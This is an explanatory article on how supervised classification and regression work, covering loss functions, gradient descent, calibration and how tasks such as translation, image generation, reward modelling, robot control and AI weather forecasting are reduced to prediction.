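# Classification and regression in modern AI, and what they can and cannot do

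## What are classification and regression, and how does a machine learn them?

Supervised learning is a way of building software from examples. Someone collects inputs, labels each with the right answer, and runs a procedure that adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs come close to those answers. The task is called classification when the answer is a category, such as spam or not spam, and regression when it is a number, such as the monthly rent of a flat.

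In November 2016, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who then led an AI team of some 1,200 people at the Chinese company Baidu, argued that almost all of AI's recent progress came from this one type of system, which takes some input A and quickly produces some simple response B. In the same article, *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016), he offered executives the rule of thumb that AI can probably take over, now or soon, any mental task that takes an ordinary person under a second. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour in security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online.

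Ng qualified the claim by calling the need for data the method's "Achilles' heel". A photo tagger needs tens to hundreds of thousands of pictures, each labelled by whether it contains people. A speech recogniser needs tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts.

The one-second rule implies that a task a person can do in half a second is a good candidate for automation, but we can't infer from it whether a task that takes an hour is one too. Ng was pessimistic in separate remarks, where he said that human intelligence does much more than map A to B and that there was "no clear path yet" to machines with higher levels of intelligence. Those remarks, like the one about data, are about the limits of a method, so judging them requires knowing how the method works.

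Plenty of software still fits Ng's description. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, notes that most decisions in real systems are small and bounded, such as whether to flag an email, which of five tools a program should use, or how urgent a support ticket is on a scale of 1 to 5. A large language model can make such decisions, but it typically takes half a second to five seconds for each one. Specialised classifiers take 10 to 70 milliseconds on comparable hardware. Roitman estimates that they also cost 40 to 400 times less, depending on the size of the model and how it runs.

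### Fitting a function to examples

*A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (Wang and Ji, 2025) uses the floor areas and monthly rents of six flats near Beihang University, taken from a rental website, as an example. They range from 45 square metres at 4,300 yuan to 78 square metres at 6,600 yuan. The floor area is the input, and the rent is the label, or the right answer for that input. The six pairs form the training set.

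Next comes a model, a function that turns inputs into predictions. Wang and Ji chose a straight line:

rent = w × area + b

The numbers w and b are the model's weights, and training means finding good values for them. (Textbooks often call b the bias, but it works like any other weight.) The best values here are w = 82.6 and b = 228.4. Each extra square metre therefore adds about 83 yuan to the predicted rent, and the predicted rent for a flat of 50 square metres is about 4,360 yuan.

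The best line is the one with the smallest loss, a single number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels and that training tries to minimise. For the largest flat, the line predicts 6,671 yuan, which is 71 too high. For an unusually cheap flat of 52 square metres, it predicts 4,524 against an actual rent of 3,800, which is 724 too high. The usual loss for regression is the average of the squared errors. The second error is about ten times the first, so it adds about a hundred times as much to the loss.

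A neural network works the same way, but with a far more flexible function in place of the line. It passes the input through many layers of simple arithmetic, and it may have billions of weights where the line has two. Wang and Ji note that a network's individual weights have no plain meaning, unlike the line's weight of 82.6, which can be read in yuan per square metre.

A formula gives the best weights for a straight line. No such formula exists for a neural network, so engineers use gradient descent, which improves the weights in small repeated steps. In the rent example, suppose b is already 228.4 and w starts at 50. The predicted rents are then mostly too low, and raising w a little reduces the loss. The gradient is the slope of the loss at that point. Its sign shows whether the loss rises or falls as w increases, and its size shows how steeply. Gradient descent moves w in the direction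 in which the loss falls, by the gradient times a small constant, and then recomputes the gradient. With a constant of 0.0001, w goes from 50 to 73.6, then to 80.1, 81.9 and 82.4, and the steps shrink as the slope flattens. With a constant ten times larger, the first step takes w to 286, the second takes it below −1,000, and w never settles.

For a network with a billion weights, the gradient is a list of a billion slopes, and each step changes all the weights at once. Going through the whole training set before every step would be too slow, so each step uses a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent. It isn't guaranteed to find the best possible weights, but it often finds useful ones.

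Machines learn rules from examples because programmers often cannot write the rules down. The course notes *Intro to supervised machine learning* contrast sorting a list, which can be specified completely, with telling cats from dogs in photographs, which is hard to specify but easy to illustrate with examples. People still do much of the work, since they decide what counts as the input and the label and gather the data. Ng credited creative choices of A and B, the input and the label, with having already changed whole industries.

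### Testing on new cases

A model needs to generalise, which means being accurate on cases that were not in the training data. A low loss on the training set is weak evidence that it does. A lookup table that stored the six flats would have a loss of zero, but it would be no help with a seventh. To measure generalisation, practitioners hold back part of their data from training as a test set and compute the error on it at the end.

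This procedure rests on an assumption. MIT's *Lecture Notes* (2025), from an introductory course on machine learning, connect it to the old philosophical problem of induction: why should past data tell us anything about the future? The field's working answer is to assume that all the cases, those in the training set and those that come later, are independent draws from one and the same source. Under that assumption the test set is a fair sample of what the model will meet, much as a good opinion poll is a fair sample of voters. (Why a rule that fits the training set should also do well on the test set is a further question, and a surprisingly hard one.)

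The rent example shows how easily someone can violate the assumption. Wang and Ji use their line to price a flat of 20 square metres at 1,880 yuan, although the smallest flat in their data is 45 square metres. Testing the line on similar flats could confirm that it works between 45 and 78 square metres, but not whether it works at 20.

A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht explain in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that if someone tries many models on the same test set and keeps the one with the smallest error, that error will understate the true error, sometimes by a lot. For example, if a hundred models that do no better than coin flips all answer the same hundred yes-or-no questions, the luckiest will probably get more than 60 right. On a hundred new questions, that model will get about 50 right.

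### Classification: scores, softmax and cross-entropy

In classification, the labels come from a fixed set of unordered categories. "Horse" is not more than "dog" in the way that 40 is more than 10. So the model computes a score for each category instead of outputting a category directly. The scores can be any numbers, and the model then converts them into probabilities.

The softmax function is the standard way to convert scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their sum. Suppose a model gives a photograph scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to all three would change nothing. A category that scores one point higher than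 another is about 2.7 times as probable.

The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right category. If the photograph shows a cat, the loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.4. If it shows a horse, the loss is −log 0.09, or about 2.4. The loss is zero when the model gives the right category a probability of 1, and 4.6 when it gives a probability of 0.01. It grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce very large losses.

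Training uses cross-entropy instead of the number of mistakes because cross-entropy changes smoothly with the predicted probabilities. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so the count has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow.

Its slope is also remarkably simple. Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, shows that with softmax and cross-entropy the gradient depends on just the gap between prediction and label. Write the label "cat" as 1 for cat, 0 for dog and 0 for horse. The gradient for each score is the predicted probability minus that label:

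- cat: 0.67 − 1 = −0.33
- dog: 0.24 − 0 = 0.24
- horse: 0.09 − 0 = 0.09

Gradient descent moves the scores in the opposite direction to these numbers, raising the score for cat and lowering the other two. It lowers dog more than horse because dog had the higher probability. If we could move the scores directly by the full amount, they would become 2.33, 0.76 and −0.09. The probability of cat would rise to 0.77 and the loss would fall from 0.41 to 0.26. In a real network the scores depend on the weights, so the procedure works back through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to each gap.

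The same approach works with more or fewer than three categories. A spam filter has two, and a language model that predicts the next token of a text (a word or piece of a word) has one for every token in its vocabulary.

### Regression: squared error and the mean

Wang and Ji trace the word "regression" to the British scientist Francis Galton, who in 1886 described how the children of unusually tall parents tend to be shorter than their parents, a "regression" towards the average. The word later became the name for fitting a function to data. It still causes some confusion, because "logistic regression" is a method for classification.

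In regression, the best prediction depends on the choice of loss. Suppose a courier makes the same trip three times, and it takes 10, 10 and 40 minutes. The model's only inputs are the start and the destination, which are the same each time, so it has to give one prediction for all three trips.

| Prediction | Sum of squared errors | Sum of absolute errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 30 |
| 15 | 675 | 35 |
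| 20 | 600 | 40 |
| 25 | 675 | 45 |
| 40 | 1,800 | 60 |

Squared error is smallest when the prediction is 20, the mean of the three labels. Absolute error, the size of each miss without squaring, is smallest when the prediction is 10, the median (the middle value when the labels are in order).

For a prediction p, the sum of squared errors is 2(p − 10)² + (p − 40)². Its slope is 6p − 120, which is zero only at p = 20, so the sum is smallest there. For absolute error, raising the prediction from 10 to 11 increases two of the errors by one minute and reduces the third by one minute, so the total rises. Lowering the prediction to 9 increases all three errors. Moving the prediction reduces the total only when more than half of the labels lie in the direction it moves. Berzal proves that, in general, the best prediction under squared error is the mean of the labels that go with an input, and the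 best under absolute error is their median.

Which answer is better depends on its use. A manager who wants to know how many hours a hundred such trips will take should use 20, because the expected total is the mean multiplied by the number of trips. A customer who wants to know how long the trip usually takes is better served by 10, and might be puzzled by a forecast of 20 minutes when the trip has never taken 20 minutes.

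The choice of loss can also be understood statistically, by treating each label as the model's prediction plus random noise and looking for the weights that make the observed labels most probable. Berzal shows that if the noise follows a bell curve, this search is the same as minimising squared error. If it follows the Laplace distribution, in which large deviations are more common, the search is the same as minimising absolute error. When the labels are categories, the same argument gives cross-entropy. Choosing a loss therefore implies an assumption about the noise. As with cross-entropy, the gradient of squared error is proportional to prediction minus label.

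### What the probabilities mean

Squared error leads to the mean, and cross-entropy similarly leads to the true share of each class. Suppose 70 out of 100 emails that look the same to the model are spam. The model has to give all 100 the same probability of being spam. The average loss is 0.69 if that probability is 50%, 0.61 at 70%, 0.76 at 90%, and 1.39 at 99%. The loss is lowest at exactly 70%, the true share.

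This holds for any number of categories. Berzal's proof splits the expected cross-entropy into two parts. One part measures how unpredictable the label is, and no model can reduce it. The other measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the true ones, and is zero only when they agree. The average loss is therefore lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities, and making them overconfident or underconfident raises it. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper.

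That is true at the minimum of the loss, which a real model may not reach. The training set has to be large enough for its frequencies to come close to the true ones, the model has to be flexible enough to express them, and gradient descent has to find the right weights. The labels matter too. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) deals with cases where experts disagree and the data record only the majority vote. Suppose seven doctors in ten would call a certain kind of skin lesion malignant. If the data set records only the majority view, every such lesion is labelled "malignant", and the loss is smallest when the model gives that label a probability of 100%. The model then learns to predict the outcome of the vote rather than the share of doctors who would call the lesion malignant.

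People who use such probabilities usually want them to be calibrated. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) informally defines a model as calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability s, the event happens in a share close to s. For example, a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the forecaster's other probabilities match how often it rains in the same way. A model that always gave the true probabilities would be calibrated, which is why Berzal connects strictly proper losses with calibrated outputs.

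The reverse does not hold, and a calibrated model may be close to useless. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) points out that such a model can predict the overall frequency every time. Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. One forecaster announces 30% every morning. Another announces 50% on half of the days and 10% on the other half, and it rains at those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps people decide whether to take an umbrella. The second also has a lower average cross-entropy loss, 0.51 compared with 0.61 for the first.

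A model's loss depends on both its calibration and its ability to separate one case from another, so the loss can fall even when calibration gets worse. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* notes that this can happen when several models are combined, a common way to improve predictions. Anyone who means to act on the probabilities themselves, such as a hospital deciding whom to screen, therefore has to check calibration separately. In principle, this only requires collecting the test cases to which the model gave about 70% and checking whether about 70% of them turned out as predicted.

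All of this concerns the probabilities the softmax outputs. When a chatbot writes that it is 90% sure, that figure is part of its text and need not match any probability inside the model. Roitman describes such written confidence figures as notoriously poorly calibrated.

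## How are translation, conversation, image generation and robot control turned into classification or regression?

None of these tasks looks like picking from a list or predicting a single number. A translation can be any of an enormous number of sentences, and an image of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of nearly 200,000 numbers that have to fit together. Engineers handle such tasks by reduction, which means turning a problem into one that an existing method can solve. In machine learning, a reduction transforms complicated examples into simpler ones, trains an ordinary model on those, and transforms the model's predictions back into an answer to the original problem (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015, *Learning Reductions that Really Work*).

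The standard example is a classifier with many categories built from models that can only answer yes or no. Sorting photographs into cats, dogs and horses takes three models, one for each animal. A photograph labeled "dog" becomes three training examples, labeled no (cat), yes (dog) and no (horse). For a new photograph, the combined classifier runs all three models and picks the animal that got a yes. If the yes-or-no models are wrong 5% of the time on average, the combined classifier is wrong at most 10% of the time. With k categories, its error rate can be up to k − 1 times the models' average error rate.

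The reductions behind modern AI systems are more elaborate, but each consists of choosing an input, a label, a loss and a source of labels.

| Task | Input | Label | Loss | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | A region of a photograph | A category and four box coordinates | Cross-entropy plus a regression loss | People who mark objects by hand |
| Translation and conversation | The text so far | The next token | Cross-entropy | The text itself |
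| Image generation | An image with noise added | The noise | Squared error | A random number generator |
| Reward models | Two answers to one request | The answer a person preferred | Cross-entropy | Human comparisons |
| Robot control | Camera images, joint positions and an instruction | The next movements | Cross-entropy, a regression loss, or both | Recordings of robots at work |

### Object detection

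A detector has to find every object in a photograph, name it and draw a box around it. The number of objects varies between photographs, so a model with a fixed set of outputs can't list them directly. *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) avoids this problem by evaluating about 2,000 candidate regions that a separate program proposes for each photograph. For each region, the network outputs a probability for every category, including a "background" category for regions that contain no object. It also outputs four numbers that correct the box's horizontal position, vertical position, width and height.

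The loss for a region is the cross-entropy on the category plus a regression loss on the four numbers. Background regions have no correct box, so their regression loss is zero. For each number, the regression loss is half the squared error when the absolute error is below 1, and the absolute error minus 0.5 otherwise. An error of 10 therefore adds 9.5 to the loss instead of 50, which keeps a few bad boxes from dominating training. Suppose the network gives the correct category a probability of 0.8 and gets two of the four numbers wrong, by 0.5 and by 2. The loss is 0.22 + 0.125 + 1.5, or about 1.85.

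Several regions usually cover the same dog. After the network has scored them all, a final step keeps the box with the highest score and discards others of the same category that overlap it too much. This reduces the 2,000 predictions to a short list of objects.

The labels take a lot of work to produce. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) hired online workers to mark 2.5 million objects in 328,000 photographs for *Microsoft COCO*. Deciding which categories appeared in each photograph took about 20,000 hours, and finding every instance took about 10,000 more. Outlining the objects took over 22 hours per thousand, or at least 55,000 hours in total. All of this would take one person working full-time about 40 years.

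### Translation and conversation

A classifier needs a fixed list of categories, and whole sentences don't provide one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible texts of just three tokens. Language models avoid the problem by choosing one token at a time. Suppose a model is learning to translate the French sentence "Le chat dort" as "The cat sleeps", and each word is one token. The probability of the translation is a product of three probabilities:

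P(The cat sleeps) = P(The) × P(cat, after "The") × P(sleeps, after "The cat")

Each factor also depends on the French sentence, which is always part of the input. The formula is exact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that any probability distribution over texts determines the probability of every possible continuation, so working token by token does not restrict which texts a model can produce. The paper compares this to people speaking one word at a time.

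One sentence therefore becomes three classification examples. The probabilities here are made up:

| Input | Label | Probability given to the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le chat dort | The | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Le chat dort / The | cat | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Le chat dort / The cat | sleeps | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The probability of the whole translation is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27. The losses add up to 1.31, which is minus the logarithm of 0.27, so lowering the total loss is the same as raising the probability of the whole translation. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran, 2026) formulates next-token prediction as supervised learning in this way, with a softmax over the vocabulary and a cross-entropy loss. It averages the loss over the positions, which would give 0.44 here.

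To translate a new sentence, the software draws a token from the trained model's probabilities (or takes the most probable one), appends it to the input and runs the model again. Real systems add an end-of-text token to the vocabulary, and the software stops when it picks that token.

Conversation works the same way, but the input is everything written so far, with markers that show who wrote what, and the label is the next token of a good reply. A reply of 200 tokens supplies 200 classification examples. Developers usually start from a model already trained on a huge amount of general text and then train it further on chosen examples of good replies, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Summarising a report and writing a program also take text as input and produce text as output, so one model can do all of these tasks without a separate set of outputs for each.

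### Labels that come with the data

A model can learn to predict the next token from ordinary text without anyone labeling it. Each token after the first is the right answer for the input made up of the tokens before it, so a document of 1,000 tokens yields 999 examples. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the labels are already in the data.

This removed the main obstacle that Ng described in 2016, at least for language. Large models now learn from trillions of tokens. Labelling just one trillion, at one second each, would take a person more than 31,000 years of uninterrupted work. Self-supervision shifts the cost from labelling to collecting text and running computers. It also allows pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text before anyone trains it for a particular job. People still write examples for supervised fine-tuning, but they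 need far fewer because the model already produces fluent text.

A trillion labels of this kind contain less information than a trillion independent ones. Kavian and colleagues stress that neighbouring examples share most of their input and come from the same document, so they are not the independent draws that ordinary test-set reasoning assumes. The labels also record what someone wrote, which may be false.

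A language model could learn to produce false sentences even if every sentence in its training data were true. Kalai and colleagues show this with a reduction in the opposite direction, from classification to text generation. They imagine a test that mixes equal numbers of valid statements and errors, which a classifier must tell apart. Any language model can be used as a classifier for this test by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that rarely generated errors would therefore also classify well. So if no classifier could tell the valid statements from the errors, a language model that matches the distribution of its training text must generate errors.

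In their result, the rate of generated errors is at least about twice the rate of mistakes on the test, minus two corrections. The corrections are small when errors far outnumber valid statements and the model's probabilities are well calibrated in a certain sense. For example, a stranger's birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, and the name doesn't reveal which is right. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid this minimum error rate, but only by failing to match the text it learned from.

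### Image generation

Making a picture from nothing doesn't look like prediction, because there is no input to predict from. Removing noise from a spoiled picture does. Diffusion models exploit this, and Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that they could produce high-quality images. To create one training example, a program takes an image x₀ from the training set and draws random noise ε from a bell curve, one number for each number in the image. It then mixes the two:

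xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The program picks the step t at random between 1 and 1,000, and the designers fix the value of ᾱₜ ("alpha bar") for each step in advance. At step 1, ᾱₜ is 0.9999 and the image is almost untouched. By step 1,000, ᾱₜ is so small that the image has a weight of about 0.006 and the mixture is practically pure noise.

The network receives xₜ and t and has to predict ε. The loss is the squared error, summed over all the numbers in the image:

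loss = ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

where ε̂ is the network's prediction. For a single pixel, suppose the clean value is 0.5, the noise is 1, and ᾱₜ is 0.64. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. If the network sees this 1 and predicts a noise of 0.7, the squared error is 0.09. The program knows the right answer because it added the noise itself, so this is another case of labels at no cost.

To make a new image, the software starts with pure noise and counts down from step 1,000. At each step the network predicts the noise, and the software subtracts a small part of that prediction, rescales the result slightly and adds a little fresh noise:

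xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂(xₜ, t)) / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ · z

Here z is the fresh noise, and σₜ sets its size. The constant βₜ controls how much noise each step removes. Ho and colleagues let it range from 0.0001 to 0.02, so the first subtraction removes only about 2% of the predicted noise.

Image generators subtract the predicted noise in small steps rather than all at once because squared error leads to the mean, as it did with the courier's trips. Pure noise contains almost no trace of any particular image, so the best prediction at step 1,000 corresponds to the average of all the training images, which is a blur. A small step moves the noise only slightly towards that blur. The random details that remain then fit some images a little better than others, so the next prediction is an average over a narrower range of images. After many steps, the range shrinks to a single sharp image,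 which depends on the starting noise.

To let users ask for a particular picture, developers give the network a caption as an extra input during training, so its noise predictions depend on the caption. A network that minimised the loss perfectly on its training set would only reproduce training images, so producing new ones depends on generalisation, as in all supervised learning.

### Reward models

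Supervised fine-tuning needs examples of good answers, but people often find it easier to recognise a better answer than to write one. A reward model learns from such judgements. A person picks the better of two answers to the same request, and that choice is the label.

The network reads each answer, together with the request, and outputs one number as its score. The Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

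P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. These probabilities again come from the softmax function, here with two categories. The loss is cross-entropy. If answer A scores 1 higher than answer B, the loss is 0.31 if the person preferred A and 1.31 if the person preferred B. Training therefore raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's.

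The model is trained by binary classification, and it learns to give a single answer a numerical score even though nobody supplied scores for training. As with any softmax, only the differences between scores are meaningful.

Learning an order from pairs is much older than chatbots. *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009) cites a 1965 work by Nilsson for a construction that turns ranking into binary classification. A ranking of d items provides d(d − 1)/2 labels, one for each pair, so a person who ranks four answers supplies six comparisons.

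Giving each answer a single score also assumes that a group's preferences fit a single ranking. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. It cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Developers use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a chatbot trains on its own answers, so any mistaken preferences the reward model has learned also shape the chatbot.

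### Robot control

Robots can learn by imitating recorded actions. A person steers a robot through a task by remote control while software records the camera images, the joint positions and the commands. Each moment of the recording becomes a training example. The input is the images and joint positions at that moment, plus an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen", and the label is the sequence of commands that came next.

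Those commands are numbers, so regression seems the natural choice. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes both regression and a discrete approach, which turns movements into tokens that a language model can predict. According to *ShowUI-π* (2025), the models RT-2 and OpenVLA use the discrete approach, dividing each number's possible values into 256 ranges and treating each range as a category. A later variant, OpenVLA-OFT, predicts the numbers directly and is trained on the absolute error of its predictions.

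The company Physical Intelligence combines the two. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a robot model with this loss:

loss = cross-entropy on tokens + α × squared error on movements

The tokens represent both text and movements. For the squared error, the model uses flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. The software mixes the recorded movements with random noise, and the network predicts the difference between the noise and the movements. In use, the model starts from noise and produces a smooth movement in ten steps. The company's engineers combined the losses because tokens make training faster, but generating movements token by token is too slow for a robot that needs 50 commands a second. They first trained with α at 0, so that only the cross-entropy counted, and then set α to 10.

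Its successor, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), also uses both losses. Cross-entropy trains a network of 4 billion weights that processes images and language. A smaller network of 860 million weights takes the larger network's internal values as input and learns to produce the movements by flow matching. The gradient of the flow-matching loss changes only the smaller network. Each time it runs, the smaller network generates a sequence of 50 commands, which covers one second on most of the robots.

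A model trained by imitation copies whatever is in the recordings, including the clumsy parts. When recordings of the same task differ in skill and strategy, it also tends to average them into a movement worse than any of the good ones. Ai and colleagues wanted to use failed attempts and runs by earlier models as well as good demonstrations, so they added to the input each recording's length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and notes on where the robot made a mistake. The model then learned from the bad recordings what bad work looks like. At run time, the software sets the quality to 5 and the mistakes to "false".

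The resulting model roughly matched specialised models at making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry, and it was faster than them at assembling boxes and folding laundry. It did worse on all three tasks when tested without the descriptions. Its training data included recordings of runs by the specialised models, which were produced by reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show what imitating people can achieve alone.

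### The choices a reduction leaves to people

A reduction fixes the form of the answer and the loss before training starts, and training can't repair a poor choice of either. Beygelzimer and colleagues show how this can go wrong in the recipe with three yes-or-no models. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that the true probabilities are 40% cat, 30% dog and 30% horse. For each animal, "no" is more likely to be right than "yes", so three perfect models all answer no. The recipe then picks one of the three animals at random and is right a third of the time, whereas always picking "cat" would be right 40% of the time. Training the same three models by regression, with squared error on labels of 1 and 0, fixes this. Their best outputs are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the recipe picks cat because its output is the largest. The regression version also made fewer mistakes on a standard set of handwritten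 digits.

Mathematically equivalent labels can still produce very different results. The network in a diffusion model can predict either the clean image or the noise, because either one can be calculated from the other and the noisy image. Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, trained the same type of network on each label and scored the results by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones (lower is better). For images of 256 by 256 pixels, the score was 8.62 when the network predicted the clean image and 372 when it predicted the noise. At 64 by 64 pixels, the scores were 3.55 and 3.63, respectively.

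Li and He attribute the gap to how much information the network has to carry. Real images have a lot of regularity, so a network can describe them compactly, but noise has none, so the network has to preserve every number. Their network processed the larger images in patches of 768 numbers, the most it could represent internally at each position. Patches of the smaller images had only 48 numbers. Ho and colleagues, however, had found early in their experiments that predicting the clean image gave worse results, so the better label seems to depend on the network and the data.

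Language models offer a similar choice. Their usual label is the next token, but developers can also train them to predict several tokens ahead. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) motivate this with earlier work on taxi routes in Manhattan, where models predicted the next step of a route almost perfectly but often failed to learn the street network and produced impossible routes. In their own experiments, predicting further ahead helped because it made the model represent situations with the same future in similar ways. But it could also teach the model false connections. In a tiny test with two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E, a model that learned to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the link from A to D, which didn't exist in the data.

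The loss also determines what counts as a mistake. "The cat is sleeping" is a good translation of "Le chat dort", but if the label after "The cat" is "sleeps", any probability the model gives to "is" raises the loss. Training on many translations reduces the problem, since some will use the other wording.

People also choose the list of categories. Lin and colleagues drew up theirs by combining existing lists with common words for visible things, and by asking several children aged 4 to 8 to name every object they could see. The researchers then voted on how common and useful each of the 272 resulting candidates was, and settled on 91. They left out sky, street and grass because these have no clear boundaries and are hard to count, so a detector trained on those 91 categories can only treat a lawn as background.

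## Should a quantity be predicted as a number or as a choice among ranges?

A model trained on squared error predicts the mean of the possible outcomes, and the mean may be a value that never occurs, like the courier's 20-minute trip. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) shows this with artificial data whose labels fall into separate bands. The predicted mean runs through the gap between the bands, where there are no data points. Adding a margin of error on both sides doesn't help much, because the margin covers the same empty space.

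This problem is minor when a model predicts a single number, but more serious when it predicts thousands of numbers that have to be consistent with each other, as in a weather map.

### Why the first AI weather forecasts were blurred

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, runs a family of neural networks called AIFS. The input is the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and the label is its state six hours from now. To forecast further ahead, the software feeds each prediction back in as input, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. AIFS trains mainly on the years from 1979 onwards in a reconstruction of the world's past weather, which already contains the labels.

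The first generation of such models minimised squared error. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two neighbouring towns, A or B, each equally likely. The table gives the squared error of three forecasts, summed over both towns.

| Forecast for A and B | Rain falls on A | Rain falls on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm and 0 mm | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 0 mm and 0 mm | 100 | 100 | 100 |
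| 5 mm and 5 mm | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first forecast describes a realistic storm, but on average it scores no better than a forecast of no rain. When the storm hits B, the forecast is penalized both for the rain it wrongly put in A and for the rain it missed in B, which meteorologists call the double penalty. A forecast of 5 mm in both towns scores best, even though that outcome cannot happen. If the storm could hit any one of ten towns, the best-scoring forecast would be 1 mm of drizzle in all ten.

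The further ahead a forecast reaches, the more outcomes are possible and the smoother their average becomes. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) compared wind maps forecast one day and ten days ahead. The version of AIFS trained on squared error had lost much of its fine detail by day ten, while ECMWF's traditional model, which simulates atmospheric physics, had kept it.

Smoothing also makes the usual way of estimating uncertainty unreliable. Weather centres run an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions, and estimate the chance of an event from the share of forecasts that predict it. If every forecast gives about 5 mm for town A, the estimated chance of more than 8 mm is zero, although the true chance is 50%. Lang and colleagues note that ensembles of models trained on squared error tend to have too little spread.

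### Training a model to produce a range of forecasts

One remedy is diffusion, the method that image generators use. At each forecast step, Google DeepMind's GenCast refines random noise into one possible state of the weather, so repeated runs give different, sharp forecasts. It was the first machine-learning model to clearly outperform ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. But it has to run its network many times for every step.

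A cheaper remedy is to change the loss. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares a whole set of forecasts with what happened. For two forecasts x₁ and x₂ and an actual value y, a common version is:

loss = ½ (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| − |x₁ − x₂|)

The first two terms penalise each forecast for its distance from the truth. The third lowers the loss when the forecasts differ, which keeps the model from predicting a middle value for both. In town A, 0 mm and 10 mm are equally likely. If both forecasts are 5 mm, the loss is always 5. If the model instead draws each forecast at random from 0 and 10, and the truth is 0, the loss is 10 when both forecasts are 10 and zero otherwise. Both forecasts are 10 a quarter of the time, so the average loss is 2.5, and it is the same if the truth is 10. CRPS therefore favours the realistic forecasts, whereas squared error on a single forecast favours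 the blurred 5 mm, with an average loss of 25 compared with 50 for a random draw.

The formula's flaw is that the loss is zero whenever one forecast is exactly right, however wrong the other is. Lang and colleagues fixed this by subtracting slightly less from the loss for disagreement between the forecasts. With their setting, forecasts of 0 and 10 give a loss of 0.125 when the true value is 0.

The software produces different forecasts from the same weather by feeding random numbers into the network's layers. During training, the network learns to turn these numbers into plausible variation. Each forecast step then takes one run of the network.

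CRPS is computed separately for each place, so the loss doesn't penalize forecasts that are inconsistent between places. A model could get the chance of rain right in both towns and still produce forecasts in which the storm hits both at once. FGN, the model in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), largely avoids this by using only 32 random numbers for the whole globe. Changing any of them alters the entire map, which pushes the network towards variation that is consistent from place to place. FGN was more accurate than GenCast and produced a 15-day forecast eight times faster, despite being a larger network and taking twice as many steps.

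### Results in daily use

ECMWF put its CRPS-trained ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation on 1 July 2025. It produces 51 forecasts four times a day. *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, ECMWF's guide for forecasters, reports that a forecast takes under a minute on one graphics processor. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) describes a year of test forecasts in which AIFS ENS improved on the physics-based ensemble by up to 25% for conditions above the surface, but did worse high in the atmosphere and on surface wind.

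Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that the AIFS models' errors several days ahead were typically 5–15% lower than those of the physics-based forecasts. Rain forecasts were about 10% better, equivalent to knowing the weather half a day to a day earlier. These figures cover both AIFS ENS and AIFS Single, which makes one forecast at a time and produces smoother forecasts. A blurred forecast can have a low average error, so these scores alone don't show whether a model can represent a storm.

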